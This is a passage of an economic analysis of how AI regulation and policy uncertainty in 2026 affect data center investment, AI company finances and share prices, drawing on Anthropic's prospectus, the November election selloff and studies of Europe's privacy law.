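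Karolyi's *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty* makes the effect of uncertainty sound larger by mentioning a decline in investment of as much as a third around the 2008–09 financial crisis. Gulen estimates that investment fell 32 percent and that uncertainty may account for almost a third of that drop, or about 10 percentage points. Even this smaller share is hard to establish, because a financial crisis makes policy less predictable and also gives companies other reasons to cut spending.

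Elections offer a cleaner test, since a recession does not usually change their dates. Finance researcher Candace Jens estimated that US firms reduce capital investment by up to 15 percent before elections, according to Tulane University's profile of her.

If AI builders responded like the average company in Gulen and Ion's study, a doubling of policy uncertainty would cut a year's investment of $600 to $800 billion by $50 to $70 billion. That cut is small compared with the growth in spending by hyperscalers, which kept growing even as legislators in dozens of states introduced restrictions on data centers.

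Some investors believed that much of the opposition to data centers would fade after the November elections, according to Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks*. A Wall Street executive said, "Capital is underwriting decades of demand while politics runs to the next election." *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) notes that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Builders may take the political risk more seriously in 2027.

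Governments can also create uncertainty by intervening case by case. During a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the two sides would probably make up within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later. He thought this style of regulation had a "chilling effect" on research. Companies can't wait for this uncertainty to end, as they could with a pending vote, because no single decision will settle it.

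### How a late permit becomes a shortage of money

Only companies that have not yet committed themselves can choose to wait. Companies that have already borrowed can quickly run short of cash if they are delayed.

Suppose a neocloud spends 100 on a data center and borrows 80 of it at 10 percent interest. Of the 100, 65 goes on servers that last six years, roughly Google's split between equipment and buildings. The servers arrive, but a permit comes a year late. The center earns no rent that year, and unpaid interest raises the debt to 88. The servers lose a sixth of their value, so the center is worth about 89. The owners' stake falls from 20 to about 1, even though customers want as much computing as before.

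A hyperscaler that had paid cash for the same center would also lose 11 on its servers, but it would have no debt to repay. The neocloud needs new loans to keep expanding, and once its stake is gone, lenders will demand more interest or refuse to lend. It therefore has to stop building before the hyperscaler does, even if its projects are just as good. The damage would be much smaller if the delay came before the servers arrived and the neocloud could use them elsewhere.

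Neocloud shares have already fallen sharply on doubts about revenue. CoreWeave's fell 17 percent in October, the week after a pessimistic forecast from the research firm Gartner, and those of two other neoclouds, Nebius and Iren, fell too. MacCarthy and Klaus cite these falls as evidence that worries about overbuilding came before the elections. CoreWeave's price rebounded in November, so its lenders had not given up on it.

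A late data center also hurts the AI developer that planned to use it. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a developer has under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running. When a project is late, the developer may have to limit customers' usage, which slows its growth and lowers its profit margin.

The cost of filling gaps in computing capacity can substantially affect a developer's profits. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Permits may have had nothing to do with that purchase, but developers would probably need more such deals if governments delayed many sites at once.

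A limit on models would hurt developers first. If a government blocked a developer's best model, the developer would have less to sell but would still owe rent on data centers that were ready to use. The builders would lose money only if the developer could not pay that rent.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

On October 26 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The filing gave outsiders a detailed look at one developer's place in this chain.

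Estimates of Anthropic's commitments vary with their date and what they include. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The total was $900.9 billion in the amended filing of November 10, including some commitments that have little to do with computing.

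Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, slightly less than it must pay in those first 12 months.

Customers have promised Anthropic far less. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic therefore needs rapid growth, as it acknowledged in the prospectus, and has been offering discounts to customers who sign fixed multiyear contracts.

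Anthropic also has large cash reserves. Mowshowitz puts them at $131 billion before the share sale. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, revenue, reserves and sale proceeds would total about $500 billion. That would cover Anthropic's commitments until then and leave about $50 billion for staff and other costs. If a ban on its best models cut revenue in half, Anthropic would fall about $95 billion short of those commitments.

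These rough calculations suggest that Anthropic could survive a long halt in growth better than a sudden loss of sales. Amodei has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. It is unclear whether that scenario allows for a strict new law.

Anthropic's prospectus listed regulation and political conflict among the risks to its business. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, reads the prospectus as showing that the company is rightly worried about its regulatory future. The Department of War had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases because of the dispute, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s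 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, so customers, like builders, may see value in waiting.

Risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of what managers expect. Companies list almost every conceivable risk, partly because doing so makes it harder for shareholders to sue. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages.

Investors who had access to those pages still bought the shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, gave an expected price of $70 to $78, but the company sold the shares at $83. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that they closed their first day at just over $97 while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. The shares later fell back, and Anthropic had earlier hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion. Buyers wanted a lower price, but they still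 funded the company.

### Would a limit on building remove a surplus?

If companies are planning more data centers than customers will pay for, a limit on building could save them money. The analyst Paul Kedrosky argues that the political backlash "might save them from themselves". In a hypothetical example from MacCarthy and Klaus, an industry plans 1,000 data centers when customers can support only 100, so stopping some of the other 900 would prevent waste.

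A smaller example shows how limiting construction can raise returns. Suppose each center costs 100, and customers will pay a total of 120 a year, after running costs, however many centers there are. With ten centers, each earns 12 a year, or 12 percent. If the government stops two from being built, the other eight earn 15 each. If investors need 15 percent to cover wear and a fair profit, eight is the right number, and the limit prevents 200 of bad investment. Customers are worse off because they pay the same total for less computing.

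The main figure behind the claim of a surplus is Gartner's October forecast that, through 2030, the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure but take in only $3.6 trillion of related revenue. Much of the equipment will still be working after 2030, so investors will not necessarily lose the other $3.4 trillion.

Suppose companies spread the $7 trillion evenly over purchases at the start of each year from 2026 to 2030, and everything they bought lasted six years. By the end of 2030, the equipment would have used up half its life, worth $3.5 trillion. Revenue of $3.6 trillion would cover that wear and leave almost nothing for electricity, staff or profit. If the forecast is correct, returns would be very poor, though less disastrous than the headline gap suggests. The true wear by 2030 would be lower, because buildings last much longer than six years and companies are likely to spend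 more in the later years.

The argument fails if demand is as large as builders expect. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) predicts a surplus but also describes a present shortage. Morgan Stanley expects demand of 56 gigawatts against 51 gigawatts of new facilities in 2027, and demand of 86 gigawatts against a supply of 68 in 2028. Google's count of tokens processed, the small pieces of text that models read and write, rose from 9.7 trillion in its May 2024 figure to more than 3.2 quadrillion two years later.

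AI use may not keep growing so fast. Businesses are moving some work to cheaper models, and Goldman Sachs has barred employees who are not engineers from using advanced AI tools. MacCarthy and Klaus also note that spending on Anthropic's largest model, Fable 5, has leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from the company's tools. This doesn't show that total demand for computing will fall, because cheaper models also need data centers and lower prices may encourage more use. The evidence for a shortage over the next two years is stronger than the evidence for a surplus, but it is little help in predicting conditions in 2030.

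In the example with ten centers, suppose customers would pay 180 a year. Each center would then earn 18 percent, and all ten would be worth building. If the government stopped two anyway, the remaining eight would earn 22.5 percent. Owners of existing data centers gain from the limit in both cases, so higher returns after a moratorium would not prove there had been a surplus.

A limit can also stop good projects as readily as bad ones, because local complaints about water use or electricity bills don't indicate whether a data center will find customers. Kedrosky estimates that 41 percent of planned capacity is in states that back a pause. If a pause stopped that share of the 1,000 planned centers in MacCarthy and Klaus's illustration at random, it would block 369 unnecessary centers and 41 useful ones, and 531 unnecessary ones would still go ahead. If companies had planned only slightly too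 many centers, the same random cut would cause a severe shortage.

Other rules distinguish better between serious and speculative plans. Some companies request power from several utilities for a data center they will build only once. MacCarthy says new requirements for these applicants have begun to remove such "phantom" projects from the utilities' waiting lists. Some of the $260 billion of project cancellations he cites for 2026 may be phantom projects, so that total probably overstates the construction lost.

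MacCarthy and Klaus expect scarcer data centers to bring another benefit by making it more expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic to race each other on training. Each company feels forced to spend heavily because the other does, they argue, and higher costs could let both concentrate on serving paying customers instead. But scarcity might lead the two companies to bid against each other for the remaining data centers. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company with that belief would probably cut other spending before it cut training.

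### Did permissive policy enlarge the boom?

If the AI boom is too large, governments may be partly responsible. In *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*, Sinha (2025) cites a speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, pointed out that significant deregulation preceded the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and 1990s, and the global financial crisis. Sinha thinks AI policy is following the same pattern and that rules would restrain unsustainable share prices.

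The comparison is loose because financial rules restrict how much banks can borrow and what they can do with depositors' money, so removing them directly allows more risk. AI safety rules do not restrict borrowing. The United States also had little AI regulation to remove. Sinha mentions only President Biden's 2023 executive order as significant. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have blocked state AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed that measure. Spending kept growing anyway, and states passed their own laws.

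Public support is a more plausible cause. The AI Now Institute argues that the federal government is already bailing out the industry with regulatory changes and public money that would protect companies if private investors withdrew. Investors who expect a rescue can take more risk because taxpayers would bear part of the loss. In the waiting example, a promise to cover two-thirds of the loss under restrictions would raise the expected gain from building now from 10 to 20, which is close to the expected gain from waiting.

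How much this has added to AI investment is unknown. An estimate would need to compare the boom with what companies would have built without the support. Large revenue growth and fear of rivals would have drawn in a great deal of money anyway. But any projects that make sense only because investors expect lenient rules or public help would be among the first to stop if policy changed. That fall in spending would be a real effect of regulation, but some of the lost projects would have been bad investments from the start.

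### Where the money could go instead

A company that dislikes one state's rules can build in another. Suppose a second state has settled rules, and the data center in the waiting example would be worth 125 there. Building there immediately yields 25, compared with 22.7 from waiting in the first state. The company therefore leaves, even though the first state would have been the better location without restrictions.

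Developers' ability to build in other states already limits the effect of state rules. Besides Pennsylvania's order, New York has a temporary moratorium on large new data centers. MacCarthy writes that Texas has also halted construction, while Axios describes only new regulatory obstacles. Despite these measures, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects data center capacity to double in 2027, and investors told Axios that they could still build in plenty of other states. As more states impose limits, though, the remaining sites will become more expensive, and developers could not avoid a federal limit by moving to another state.

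Moving abroad is harder because a developer would need power, chips and permission to export them, and would still have to serve customers at home. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster. It also warned that Washington might restrict dealings with China and that Beijing might respond by limiting access to American models. An American developer therefore could not easily escape domestic rules by moving to China, but a Chinese competitor could gain customers even if no American company moved.

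The effect also depends on the type of rule. If the United States restricted only data center construction, companies could build in Canada or the Persian Gulf and keep buying Nvidia's chips, so American construction would suffer much more than AI share prices. If it restricted which models companies could sell to Americans, moving the data centers would not help, because the rule would apply no matter where the models ran. A cap on training could apply to American companies wherever they built, but foreign rivals could continue unless their own governments adopted similar limits.

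## How markets reacted to the threat of restrictions in 2026

Investors twice faced the threat of limits on AI in the autumn of 2026. In September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and in November American voters backed limits on data centers in nearly every place that voted on them. AI shares fell both times. The September fall was small and soon reversed, but the November fall included the stock market's worst day since April 2025, and people still disagree about what caused it.

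An event study estimates the effect of news by comparing a share's return around it with the return expected without it. The expected return usually comes from the share's past relationship with the whole market:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b is how much the share price normally moves for each 1 percent move in the market, and a is its usual drift, which is close to zero over a single day. Suppose Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. If the index falls 0.5 percent and Nvidia falls 3.4 percent, the market accounts for 1 percentage point of Nvidia's fall and the news for the other 2.4.

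The method works best when the news is a surprise, arrives at a known time and affects only a few companies. It works poorly when the news moves the whole market, because subtracting the market's fall then removes part of the effect. This is a serious problem with AI, since Nvidia and the hyperscalers make up so much of the index.

### The September call for a slowdown

On Monday, September 14, investors responded to calls by Amodei and other AI executives for an industry slowdown. The Nasdaq composite fell 0.6 percent and the S&P 500 0.5 percent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Chipmakers fell further, with Nvidia down 3.4 percent and the memory-chip maker Micron down 5.3 percent.

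Prices recovered quickly. Nvidia's shares made up their loss in less than three weeks, and by about the start of October the company was worth a record $5.7 trillion. The Nasdaq composite also set a record in October, at about 27,600, nearly 5 percent above its level before the executives spoke. Between their remarks and these records, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new data center permits until the state completed an audit. Texas has more planned data centers than any other state, but the order did not prevent the records. It may have had little force, since *What investors are watching* (Peck, 2026) reported that critics had documented permits still moving forward.

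The September fall is weak evidence about the effect of regulation. A half-percent fall in the S&P 500 is ordinary; early in November, option prices implied a typical daily move of about 1 percent. The executives who asked for a slowdown also had no power to impose one on their rivals. Investors could have sold few shares because they thought a binding slowdown was unlikely, even if they believed it would be very costly.

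### The election and the two days after it

The November 3 elections affected data center builders more directly. Mollman (2026) reports in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* that ten states had 41 ballot measures on data centers, and voters supported some kind of restriction or ban in all but one. Democrats, who were more skeptical of data centers than Republicans, won both houses of Congress.

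Investors had paid even more attention to the governors, who have the most direct power over construction. Peck cites the research firm Cleanview, which estimated that the winners of ten governors' races would help set the rules for 67.4 gigawatts of planned data centers, worth $2.5 trillion. That is more data center capacity than the United States now has in operation. About a quarter of planned construction is in Texas, where the Democrat Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new approvals.

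On November 4, the day after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 rose 1.6 percent. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 3 percent, its best post-midterm day in 44 years. Oil prices had fallen more than 8 percent, and investors seemed to hope a divided government would make policy steadier, according to Gioino (2026) in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*.

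The next day the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq composite fell 5.5 percent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4 percent, or roughly $2.3 trillion. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* that makers of chips and networking gear took some of the heaviest losses. The table uses closing figures from Stanciuc and Mollman.

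| Company or index | Role in the boom | Change on November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | sells AI chips | −17.3% |
| Micron | sells memory chips | −17% |
| CoreWeave | rents out AI chips | −9.8% |
| Nvidia | sells AI chips | −9.3% |
| GE Vernova | sells power equipment | −7.5% |
| S&P 500 | the wider market | −4.4% |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet | pay for data centers | −2% to −4% |

Companies that sell data center equipment lost far more than the hyperscalers that buy it. A limit on building would have roughly this effect, because suppliers would lose sales, while hyperscalers would spend less and their existing data centers would become scarcer. Before the vote, Peck reported that hyperscalers would broadly be fine under harsher rules and that neoclouds were more at risk.

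The pattern was different a week earlier, when Alphabet's shares lost almost 13 percent on October 29, apparently because investors feared it was wasting money on data centers. On November 5, the shares lost no more than 4 percent, and investors seemed more worried that companies would build too little than too much. But suppliers would suffer in the same way if the hyperscalers decided to cut spending themselves, so the November 5 pattern alone does not show that investors feared new laws.

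The fall in GE Vernova's shares suggests that investors expected fewer data centers. According to Zhitong Finance's *AI trading is facing a “political backlash”!*, Morgan Stanley analysts had argued in August that the company would benefit if states made data centers generate their own electricity. If investors had expected that kind of rule, the shares should have held up better.

### Recovery and a second fall

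Technology shares began to recover the next day, Friday, November 6. AMD gained about 11 percent, which cut its two-day loss to about 8 percent. Dan Ives, a well-known technology bull at Yorkville Ives, told Mollman that investors had acted as if the Democratic victories would end AI construction in the United States, which he did not expect.

By November 11 the S&P 500 had recovered nearly all of the loss, according to the Associated Press's *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was* (2026). CoreWeave rose 24.7 percent that day after reporting a smaller loss than analysts expected and raising its revenue forecast. It also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the next three months, which eased doubts about whether it could pay its bills. The election results had not changed, and Hinojosa was still about to become governor.

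Then prices fell again. By November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the S&P 500 had fallen for seven trading days in a row, its longest losing streak since 2020. Tangermann (2026) reported in *The Economy Is Low Key Crashing Right Now* that the Nasdaq composite had lost all its gains for the year. Anthropic's shares had dropped from a high of more than $111 almost to their offer price of $83.

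AI shares partly recovered at the end of November. Anthropic gained 15.9 percent on November 30, and Alphabet gained 7.4 percent after analysts praised its latest AI model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). The recovery did not last, and on December 4 technology shares lost 3.8 percent while health care shares rose 1.6 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026).

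The table shows the S&P 500 over these weeks. The final figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026), and the figures marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

| Date | S&P 500 | Compared with Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| October record | about 7,820 | +3.4% |
| November 3, Election Day | about 7,570 | none |
| November 4 | 7,689 | +1.6% |
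| November 5 | 7,354 | −2.8% |
| November 11 | 7,619 | +0.7% |
| November 30 | 7,345 | −2.9% |
| December 4 | 7,302 | −3.5% |

A month after the election, the index was near its November 5 close. In between, it had recovered almost completely and then fallen again, possibly for different reasons.

### The dispute over the cause

President Trump blamed the election, writing on November 5 that "The Stock Market crashed today because the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday." MacCarthy and Klaus call this a rewriting of history. They argue that AI shares had already fallen sharply because investors realized that revenue would not justify the spending, and they cite Gartner's October forecast of a large gap between the two.

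They are right about the timing of much of the fall. Just over half of the Nasdaq composite's drop from its October record to its November 5 close came before that day. The Nasdaq 100 was already in a correction on November 2, the day before the vote, according to MarketWatch's *The Texas governor's race might be a make-or-break contest* (2026).

But a fall before an election can still be a reaction to it if investors anticipate the result. MarketWatch listed political opposition to data centers among the reasons for the earlier losses. It also suggested that worry about a Hinojosa victory may have contributed to the November 2 fall, after two late polls put her ahead. So not all of the October losses support MacCarthy and Klaus. A forecast published on October 14 also does not explain why the market's worst day in 19 months came on November 5.

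The one-day delay is a better objection to Trump's account, because the market rose on Wednesday even though everyone knew the main results by that morning. But shares in the companies most exposed to construction limits fell that same day. Vistra, a power company, fell 14 percent, and Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centers, fell 13 percent. Gioino attributes both falls to fears of moratoriums.

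Nvidia also fell 3.2 percent on Wednesday, even though the market rose. If it normally moves twice as much as the S&P 500, it should have risen 3.2 percent, so it did 6.4 points worse than expected. On Thursday, when the market fell, it should have lost 8.8 percent and it lost 9.3. By this measure, nearly all of Nvidia's abnormal fall came on Wednesday. The calculation probably understates Thursday's effect, because AI shares were dragging down the index used for comparison, but it suggests that investors in AI suppliers responded to the election at once.

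Other news may also have contributed to Thursday's losses. The chip companies Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11 percent after weak technology earnings. Those earnings may have worsened the fall in chip shares, but they do not explain the losses at power companies. South Korea's main index had fallen more than 5 percent overnight, and Taiwan's had fallen 3.2 percent. These declines may have added to investors' alarm, but they could also have been reactions to the American vote, since Korean and Taiwanese companies supply much of the hardware.

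Interest rates do not explain the November 5 selloff. Higher rates hurt AI companies by making borrowing more expensive and raising the discount rate, but the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell that day, from 4.90 to 4.84 percent. Reports on unemployment claims and productivity were good, so there was no obvious new reason to fear a recession. However, Associated Press' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) noted that AI shares had been swinging for months on worries that expensive borrowing would slow construction, and described the election as an additional challenge.

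Rising interest rates better explain the fall after November 11. A bad inflation report on November 10 pushed bond yields up, and by December 2 the ten-year yield was 5.08 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week. Yields had risen about a quarter of a percentage point since November 5. If that rise passed fully and permanently into the discount rate, the example company with 6 percent growth would lose nearly 6 percent of its value. An analyst quoted by Tangermann blamed the sell-off around Anthropic's listing on rising financing costs and signs of trouble in lending.

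The growing likelihood of tighter limits on chip exports probably contributed to the second fall. By estimates Tangermann cites, as much as 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from demand connected to China.

Fear of regulation persisted after November 5. *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (Condon, 2026) listed Democratic promises to crack down on the industry alongside bubble fears and financing costs. But late November brought less new information about limits on building than about inflation, borrowing and Nvidia.

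Trump is therefore probably right that the election set off the crash on November 5, although shares were already weak. MacCarthy and Klaus have the better explanation of the October losses. Rising interest rates and the trouble at Nvidia explain the second fall better than either the election or Gartner's forecast does.

### Bank of America's forecast

In August a Bank of America team led by the strategist Michael Hartnett predicted that AI shares would surge into a "bubbly 2027" if Republicans kept the Senate and Abbott won again in Texas. If Democrats took the Senate and beat Abbott, the team expected American shares to drop by more than 10 percent, the dollar to weaken and bond yields to fall, according to 凤凰网's *AI牛市还能涨多久？* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The team called the Texas race a referendum on the cost of living and AI data centers.

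Reports disagree about when Bank of America expected US stocks to fall more than 10% if Republicans lost the Senate. 龙's *美银：如果共和党中选输掉参议院，美股将跌超10%* describes a follow-up note of August 23 that expected the fall by the end of 2026, but Zhitong Finance's translated account puts it in the next year.

Democrats met both conditions, and the forecast has been partly right so far. AI shares fell sharply, and the Nasdaq 100 hit a low in late November, 20 percent below its record. But the index had already fallen more than 10 percent from that record before vote counting began. On December 4 the S&P 500 was only 3.5 percent below its Election Day close, although it had been somewhat lower in late November. Bond yields fell on November 5, as Hartnett expected, but then rose well above their starting point. That rise is another sign that something besides the election was affecting markets by December.

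According to 龙, Hartnett expected a Democratic Senate to hurt shares by threatening both financial deregulation and political support for AI spending, so even a perfect forecast would not have isolated the effect of AI rules. Strategists at Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley had said technology shares could rally whoever won, and the overall market did rise for a day.

Hartnett's team also suggested that prices might overreact because fund managers already held so many shares. In August their holdings were at the 99th percentile of the historical range, 李 reported in *中期选举成AI牛市分水岭？*. When nearly everyone already owns shares, few buyers remain to absorb sudden sales. This could have made the November 5 fall larger than investors' estimate of the damage from new rules justified, which would also help explain the quick recovery.

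Investors were also worried about the wider economy. The day before the vote, Bank of America's economists called a sustained fall in AI shares a major risk to the global economy, according to Lichtenberg's *‘A major risk to the global economy’* (2026).

### From a price fall to the effect of a rule

Even if the election caused all of the November 5 fall, the fall does not directly show how much a strict rule would reduce the value of AI companies, because share prices reflect only the probability of a rule before it passes. Suppose investors believe a moratorium would cut the value of AI companies by 30 percent. If they raise its chance from 10 to 30 percent, the expected loss goes from 3 to 9 percent, and prices fall by about 6 percent. Prices would fall much further if the moratorium became certain.

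The calculation can also run backward:

effect of the rule ≈ fall in price / rise in the rule's probability

The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent on November 5. If the election made a rule 20 percentage points more likely, the implied effect of the rule is a fall of 32 percent (6.4 / 0.20), a severe bear market by the usual thresholds. If it made the rule 50 points more likely, the implied fall is about 13 percent, which would count as a correction.

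Nobody measured how much the probability changed, but forecasts for Texas give a rough idea. Six days before the vote, *Texas Governor 2026 forecast* (2026), from the small forecasting site Call the Map, gave Hinojosa a 16 percent chance of winning. *Gina Hinojosa’s Chances of Beating Greg Abbott* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the final *New York Times*/Siena and AtlasIntel polls each put her one point ahead. Her victory would have surprised an investor who trusted the forecast, but one who trusted the polls would have thought it about as likely as a loss.

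Suppose both investors thought Hinojosa had a 50 percent chance of imposing a lasting moratorium if she won, and that Abbott would never impose one. Her victory then raised the chance of a moratorium by 42 percentage points for the investor who trusted the forecast and by 25 points for the one who trusted the polls. The implied effect of a moratorium is about 15 percent using the forecast and 26 percent using the polls.

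These figures are probably too high for Texas alone, because investors also learned about other states and about Congress that week. Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with the election. The estimate depends even more on the period chosen. By November 11 the Nasdaq composite was only about 1 percent below its level before the crash. If that 1 percent fall is used instead of 6.4 percent, the implied effect of a Texas moratorium drops to between 2 and 4 percent. But the longer period also includes other news, such as CoreWeave's results, which may have hidden a lasting loss.

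The November 5 fall could also understate the effect. Investors had been selling AI shares for weeks, partly because they feared limits on building, and a calculation that starts on November 4 leaves out those losses.

Greater uncertainty can lower prices as well. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move, rose more than 65 percent on November 5. Part of the fall in prices may have been the discount investors demand for uncertainty, as Pástor and Veronesi's model predicts. That discount could shrink once Hinojosa and other new governors publish their rules.

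The vote also concerned only data centers. It gave investors little information about a cap on training or a waiting period for new models, so the November fall cannot be used to predict the effect of either. The executives' call in September was closer to those proposals, but it barely moved the market and had no legal force.

The fall in prices did not mean AI spending would fall. Before the election, Ariana Salvatore of Morgan Stanley told Peck that even a Democratic sweep would not necessarily end AI spending. The bank noted that slower construction could even help lenders, because companies would need to sell fewer bonds. After the vote, the trade group for data center owners promised continued expansion, but it did not tell Mollman whether any company was delaying projects.

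### Ten years of news about AI risk

Studies of many smaller events avoid some of these problems, because chance events on any one day affect the results less. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and some kind of risk. A computer program grouped words that often appeared together into 18 topics, and Shen kept the 14 that dealt with AI's dangers. Shen then matched these topics to an existing classification of AI risks to get four daily measures of news about privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

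Shen estimated how each company's shares moved when one of these measures rose unexpectedly. Every month, Shen sorted the companies into fifths by that sensitivity, much as Borri and colleagues did with AI use, and compared the five groups' returns in the next month.

Only the misinformation measure clearly predicted returns. Shares in the fifth of companies most sensitive to it had a higher alpha, the return left after adjusting for known patterns in share returns, than shares in the least sensitive fifth. The difference was 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points a month, or about 6 to 7 percentage points a year.

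Despite its name, the misinformation measure is mostly about politics, since it comes entirely from a single topic covering elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. Shen concludes that a rise in the measure tends to mean clearer policy. Companies that benefit from clearer policy do badly when policy becomes less clear, so investors want a higher return for owning them. Shen also found that the most sensitive companies grow their assets faster, which fits Gulen and Ion's finding that policy uncertainty discourages investment.

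If Shen is right, clear rules could help the boom by lowering the return that investors demand. Aniket Shah, who leads Washington policy work at the investment bank Jefferies, made a similar argument to clients in August. He expected AI infrastructure shares to swing widely in the short run but thought investors would gain if the federal government replaced the patchwork of state rules.

However, Shen has little evidence for this reading. The measure counts political news about AI but does not record whether the news made policy clearer. A new law can settle some questions and raise others, as the EU's AI Act did for companies unsure how to comply. Shen also chose the interpretation after seeing the result. If the most sensitive companies had earned less, Shen could have read the same peaks as evidence that investors feared regulation.

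Two of Shen's checks weaken this interpretation. Changes in the measure were almost uncorrelated with changes in Baker and colleagues' index of policy uncertainty, although that index covers all economic policy and might miss a change specific to AI. The pattern also appeared before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when strict AI regulation was a remote prospect for most companies.

The return difference is fairly fragile. Before the adjustments it was 0.43 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from chance. Shen calculated 75 versions of the adjusted figure, and only 24 were statistically significant, 14 of them by a looser standard than economists normally use. A different method, which estimated the reward for exposure across about 3,700 companies each month, gave significant results in all 30 versions. But in the month after Shen sorted companies by their sensitivity to the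 news, the gap between the top and bottom groups was only about 5 percent of its original size, so investors would have had trouble identifying the companies that supposedly carried this risk.

News about data centers falls under the category of social and environmental harm, and news in that category had no reliable effect on returns. Shen warns that this does not prove such news is unimportant, because the measure combines electricity use with job losses, automation and health care, which may move share prices in different directions. The articles also end in December 2025, before New York paused large data centers and Texas elected a governor who had promised to do the same.

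## Studies of what technology rules did to investment

Share prices in 2026 mostly reflected investors' guesses about rules that did not exist yet. Economists have also studied what happened after earlier technology rules took effect, usually by comparing companies or places under a rule with similar ones outside it. The standard method is called difference-in-differences:

effect of the rule = change under the rule − change outside it

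The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without the rule. It measures the gap between them, which can widen even if neither group declines. Suppose European start-ups close 100 deals a month before a law and 111 after it, while American start-ups go from 100 to 150. European deals are 26 percent lower than if they had kept pace with American ones.

Europe's privacy law and France's labor law made business more expensive but did not stop it. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and New York's 2026 pause on large data centers come closer to strict AI regulation.

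### Venture funding after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how organizations collect and use personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and regulators began enforcing it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) examines venture deals made from January 2014 to April 2019, in which investors bought stakes in young companies. Monthly deals in European ventures fell 26.1 percent relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The relative decline was 30.3 percent for ventures up to three years old and about 31 percent for those that relied most on data. The decline was largest in the first six months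 of enforcement.

Most of the fall came when enforcement began, two years after the law passed, although deals for consumer businesses had dropped earlier. Start-ups often follow large platforms' approach to compliance, and many platforms announced their plans only around the enforcement date. So the uncertainty that makes investors wait can continue after a law passes.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separated American investors from European ones. A new version of the paper (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) replaces those estimates. It compares industries that depend heavily on data with other industries, in both Europe and the United States, so a general slump in European venture funding would not produce the result.

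| Study | What it measures | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Jia, Jin and Wagman | all deals in European ventures | −26.1% |
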